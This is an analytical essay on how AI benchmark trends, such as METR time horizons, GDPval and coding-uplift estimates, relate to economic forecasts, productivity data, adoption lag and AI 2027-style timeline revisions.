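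Hong and colleagues suggest that the economic effect lags because work that meets 65 percent of the requirements is not good enough. On their account, employers will hand over more tasks as models reach 100 percent on them. The threshold is probably less sharp than that, since a flawed draft can still save time. But their explanation fits the chart-making task, which Epoch now partly automates. Epoch was both the tester and the employer, so it already knew that the result met its needs. Other firms would have to find out whether the result met theirs and then reorganize the work, and a better benchmark can help only with the first step.

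## What benchmark trends can tell economic forecasters

Forecasters can use a benchmark to estimate how capable AI is at a task now and how fast it is improving. The second estimate can be useful even when the first is badly off.

Ho's February 2026 piece for Epoch AI uses the publishing task as an example, which depends on visual computer use. Time horizons for this kind of work are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, so a headline horizon of five hours could correspond to three minutes. But Ho notes that these horizons are growing about as fast as METR's, doubling roughly twice a year, and expects very fast progress if that continues.

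### The messiness tax

The computer scientist Boaz Barak applies the same reasoning to real work in general in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. Real tasks are often messy, with unclear goals, missing context or success that is hard to measure. Barak is sure that there is a "messiness tax" on models' performance in such work but is not convinced that it affects the slope of the trend. It may only multiply the length of task a model can handle by some constant below 1.

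If so, the tax only causes a delay. Suppose the horizon on messy work is *k* times shorter than on clean tasks and doubles every *D* months. It will reach today's clean-task level after:

delay = D × log₂(k)

A 40-fold gap is 5.3 doublings and a 100-fold gap is 6.6. The table shows the delay at four doubling times: the 3.6 months Faisal reports for software, the six months Barak assumes, a slower 12 months, and the roughly 20 months METR estimated for Tesla's self-driving system.

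| Doubling time on messy work | Delay with a 40-fold gap | Delay with a 100-fold gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3.6 months | 19 months | 24 months |
| 6 months | 32 months | 40 months |
| 12 months | 64 months | 80 months |
| 20 months | 106 months | 133 months |

If the horizons on clean tasks and messy work both double every six months, messy work stays 32 to 40 months behind. If the horizon on messy work doubles only every 12 months while the clean-task horizon still doubles every six, the ratio between them doubles every year. By the time messy work reached today's clean-task level, the clean-task horizon would be 1,600 to 10,000 times longer than it is today.

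These delays are based on the gap for computer use, and nobody has measured *k* for messy work as a whole. Other comparisons give very different values. METR's staff fixed issues in their own code 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors did, and time horizons are based on contractors' times. If missing context were the only problem, that difference in speed would mean a delay of 14 to 25 months, with time horizons doubling every six months.

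Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the gap for randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies is a factor of only two or three, or 6 to 10 months. Naam's estimates for OpenAI and Google imply about 30 months. Naam used a different baseline and a stricter success rate, but both estimates concern work inside AI companies. Even if forecasters agreed on the slope, they could still disagree by about two years.

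Barak also explains why the slope could matter so much to the economy. If the share of tasks that take a person at least a given time is inversely proportional to that time, each doubling of the horizon halves the share that AI cannot do. Four doublings, which take two years, would then raise the share of an industry's tasks that AI can do from 50 to 97 percent. Barak calls this assumption extremely aggressive because it ignores how slowly firms take up new technology. Such a jump would also break with the past 80 years, in which the automated share of tasks grew slowly and steadily.

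### What METR found about the slope

METR scored its tasks for messiness, using features such as changing conditions, limited resources and mistakes that are hard to recover from. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. This is the most direct evidence that the tax is constant. But a program could score even the messier tasks, so the comparison left out work that only a person can judge. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people assess the work as a whole instead.

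The 40-to-100-fold figure comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which used published results from nine benchmarks. Horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and software were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Visual computer use had far shorter horizons but a similar doubling time, which put it about two years behind. For a 40-to-100-fold gap and a four-month doubling time, the formula gives nearly the same lag, 21 to 27 months.

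Computer use was the only domain in the study with such short horizons, so METR could not tell whether other weak areas would catch up or stagnate. Computer use may also be a poor guide to progress on messy work. On OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, 75 percent of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, according to its developers. Engineers can work on click accuracy directly, but a model's failure to identify what a client wants is harder to fix.

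Self-driving was the only domain that METR did not measure with a benchmark, and it improved most slowly. This is evidence against assuming that AI improves at the same rate in every domain, but driving differs from office work in too many ways for it to be conclusive. METR said it did not know whether real tasks differ from benchmarks by a constant factor or in their rate of progress. Its data also largely did not cover the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

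The slope depends on the choice of tasks even within software. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new set made older models look weaker and some recent ones stronger.

### Why unmeasured abilities may improve more slowly

A more pessimistic argument is that the slope is misleading too, because developers improve what they can measure. Training a model on hard exam questions may help it with similar tasks without teaching it to decide what matters in a confusing situation at work. If that ability were easy to measure, someone would probably have built a benchmark for it, and developers would already be using the scores to improve their models. The abilities that benchmarks miss should therefore advance more slowly than the ones they cover.

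METR acknowledges a similar problem with benchmark tasks, which are easy to score and therefore easy to train for. Benchmark designers may also favor areas where they expect progress soon. If they do, even a large collection of benchmarks could all show rapid growth without being representative.

Redwood Research's piece offers some evidence from 2026. Its author estimates that models' time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. The author had expected them to be four times longer. On such tasks, a model can write its own tests and revise its work until the work passes. Easy checking therefore helps both when developers train the model and when the model does the task.

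The author finds that models' judgment is improving much more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. This may be because judgment depends mainly on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The author guesses that pretraining progresses two or three times more slowly than AI overall. If judgment limits AI on messy work, doubling times of 12 to 18 months would be more realistic than six months.

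But Redwood Research also reports that the gap between METR's tasks and AI companies' internal work does not seem to be growing rapidly, even though AI appears to be improving faster on easily checked tasks than on METR's. This evidence supports the pessimistic argument less than the factor of 20 suggests, and it rests partly on one researcher's experience.

How far improvement spreads to unmeasured abilities depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) considers two explanations. Models may have a general ability that lifts all their scores, which would probably lift unmeasured abilities as well. Or companies may work separately on each domain, for example by buying training data for it, in which case the domains they neglect would gain little. Forecasters cannot tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right.

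### When firms lag behind the technology

Benchmarks could also be broadly accurate measures of what AI can do while firms take time to use it widely, a delay called adoption lag. OpenAI presented GDPval with this in mind, treating tests of ability as leading indicators, and adoption and economic growth as lagging ones.

Ho's criticism of GDPval as a leading indicator may have been premature. A leading indicator is supposed to change before the economy does, and Ho was writing soon after models matched experts on GDPval. AI's failures when Epoch tried it on its own work are stronger evidence that adoption lag isn't the whole explanation, since Epoch was willing to use AI and had set up the tasks for it.

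Even keen adopters may see little gain if people remain the bottleneck. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on a study of coding agents. Developers using them produced more code but did not ship more software, because human review offset the gains.

Barak uses a model by the economist Benjamin Jones to show how large this effect can be. If AI cannot do a share *ρ* of the work and does the rest *λ* times as productively as a person, productivity rises by a factor of:

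1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

If AI does half the work ten times as productively, total output rises by a factor of only 1.8. Even infinitely fast AI could only double it. A forecaster could be right about both the level and the slope of AI performance on half of a job and still greatly overestimate the effect on output.

Automating one task can also shift the bottleneck to another. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast. If AI learned to write better questions in advance, the staff would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions. Ho warns that forecasters who reduce a job to one task and predict when AI will master it will probably expect automation too soon.

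### How AI 2027 added time for the gaps

In *Timelines Forecast*, published with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to estimate the gaps one by one. They asked when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The forecasters started with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. By extending past scores along an S-shaped curve, they estimated that models would score about as well as the best human in 2026. They then listed what such a model might still lack and estimated how many months closing each gap would take at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied separate estimates.

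| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

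The sums are only a rough guide, because the median of a total need not equal the sum of the medians. The full model also shortened the wait to allow for AI speeding up its own development, and lengthened it to allow for possible slowdowns such as adoption lag.

This method lets readers see where forecasters disagree. The row on vague instructions comes closest to messiness, and FutureSearch's estimate for it is three times Lifland's. Lifland's 80 percent interval ran from less than a month to almost four years. Lifland and Jurkovic had better data on time horizons and costs than on the other gaps, so the estimates that matter most to this dispute were largely judgment. The forecast also covered only coding in an AI company. An economic forecaster would need a similar list of gaps for nursing, sales and many other kinds of work.

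### From time horizons to the November 2026 forecast

By 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, was looking for alternatives to time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out that nobody knows what horizon, if any, would be long enough for an AI company to replace its programmers with AI. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's software engineers.

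Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the starting uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the wait would be 33 to 44 months using METR's range and 13 months using the employees' figure. Unlike a benchmark, uplift measures how much AI helps with actual work, but people disagree about how much it helps them.

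The three authors worked together but interpreted the evidence differently. In their overall August forecasts, their median dates for AI that could replace a company's programmers ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and later to November 2027.

A much larger revision came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

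Their most important evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4 percent.

METR's estimate is partly a benchmark trend. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it concerns well-defined tasks and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, and AI's contribution would then be only about 1.3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers cannot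 check it. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If abilities that benchmarks miss are improving more slowly, the November forecast is probably too early, especially for "virtually all tasks". Some of its supporting calculations are less affected by this problem. Extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggests that AI will replace researchers in mid-2028, while Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated suggest late 2027. These measures cover real work, but they come from companies with plentiful context and every reason to adopt AI quickly. A forecast for the wider economy would have to allow for slower adoption.

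### What economic data can reveal

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. This growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, so productivity growth had not obviously accelerated because of AI. But that is the expected result of a constant messiness tax, slower progress on unmeasured abilities, or slow adoption.

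Productivity data can rule out a very large effect from AI so far, but they are too coarse to rule out a moderate one. By Jones's formula, doubling productivity on 5 percent of all work would raise total productivity by 2.6 percent. Over three years, that is less than one percentage point a year, which other changes in the economy could hide. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* also includes an estimate that US growth figures are about 0.3 percentage points too low because they miss most of the income that the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the country. But that income comes from building AI, so it is a poor measure of how much AI's users produce.

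AI companies' revenue responds faster. In a reader discussion at Second Thoughts, one commenter cited an assessment that put revenue at leading AI companies at 80 percent of the level AI 2027 had predicted, but uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, at only 17 percent. A reply added that revenue had since passed the prediction. Customers evidently found AI worth paying for well before it sped up research as much as AI 2027 had predicted.

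Rising revenue makes it hard to argue that benchmark scores have improved without any practical gains. But, as in 2025, revenue does not measure how much work AI is automating, and it could be growing either because AI is better or because firms are catching up with what it could already do. Falling prices also make revenue harder to interpret. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance drops about 13-fold a year. AI Forecast Ledger relays a TechCrunch report from October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. One company's shortfall is weak evidence about the slope, because customers may have chosen a competitor or the projections may have been too high.

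Surveys come closest to separating the effects of slow adoption from those of limited AI ability. In a poll of 1,106 employed US adults that Epoch and Ipsos published in August, one in five said AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. Epoch's polling also shows that people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task. Slow adoption therefore cannot fully explain why economic impact has trailed benchmark progress, because many people have adopted AI and still do much of each task themselves. But the polling does not establish whether AI failed at the rest or people never tried using it for those parts.

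A survey that followed the same workers could help show whether the models' ability or users' inexperience limits how much work they hand over to AI. If experienced users began handing over whole tasks soon after a better model came out, the older model's ability had probably been the limit. If they handed over more each month while using the same model, they were still learning what it could do.
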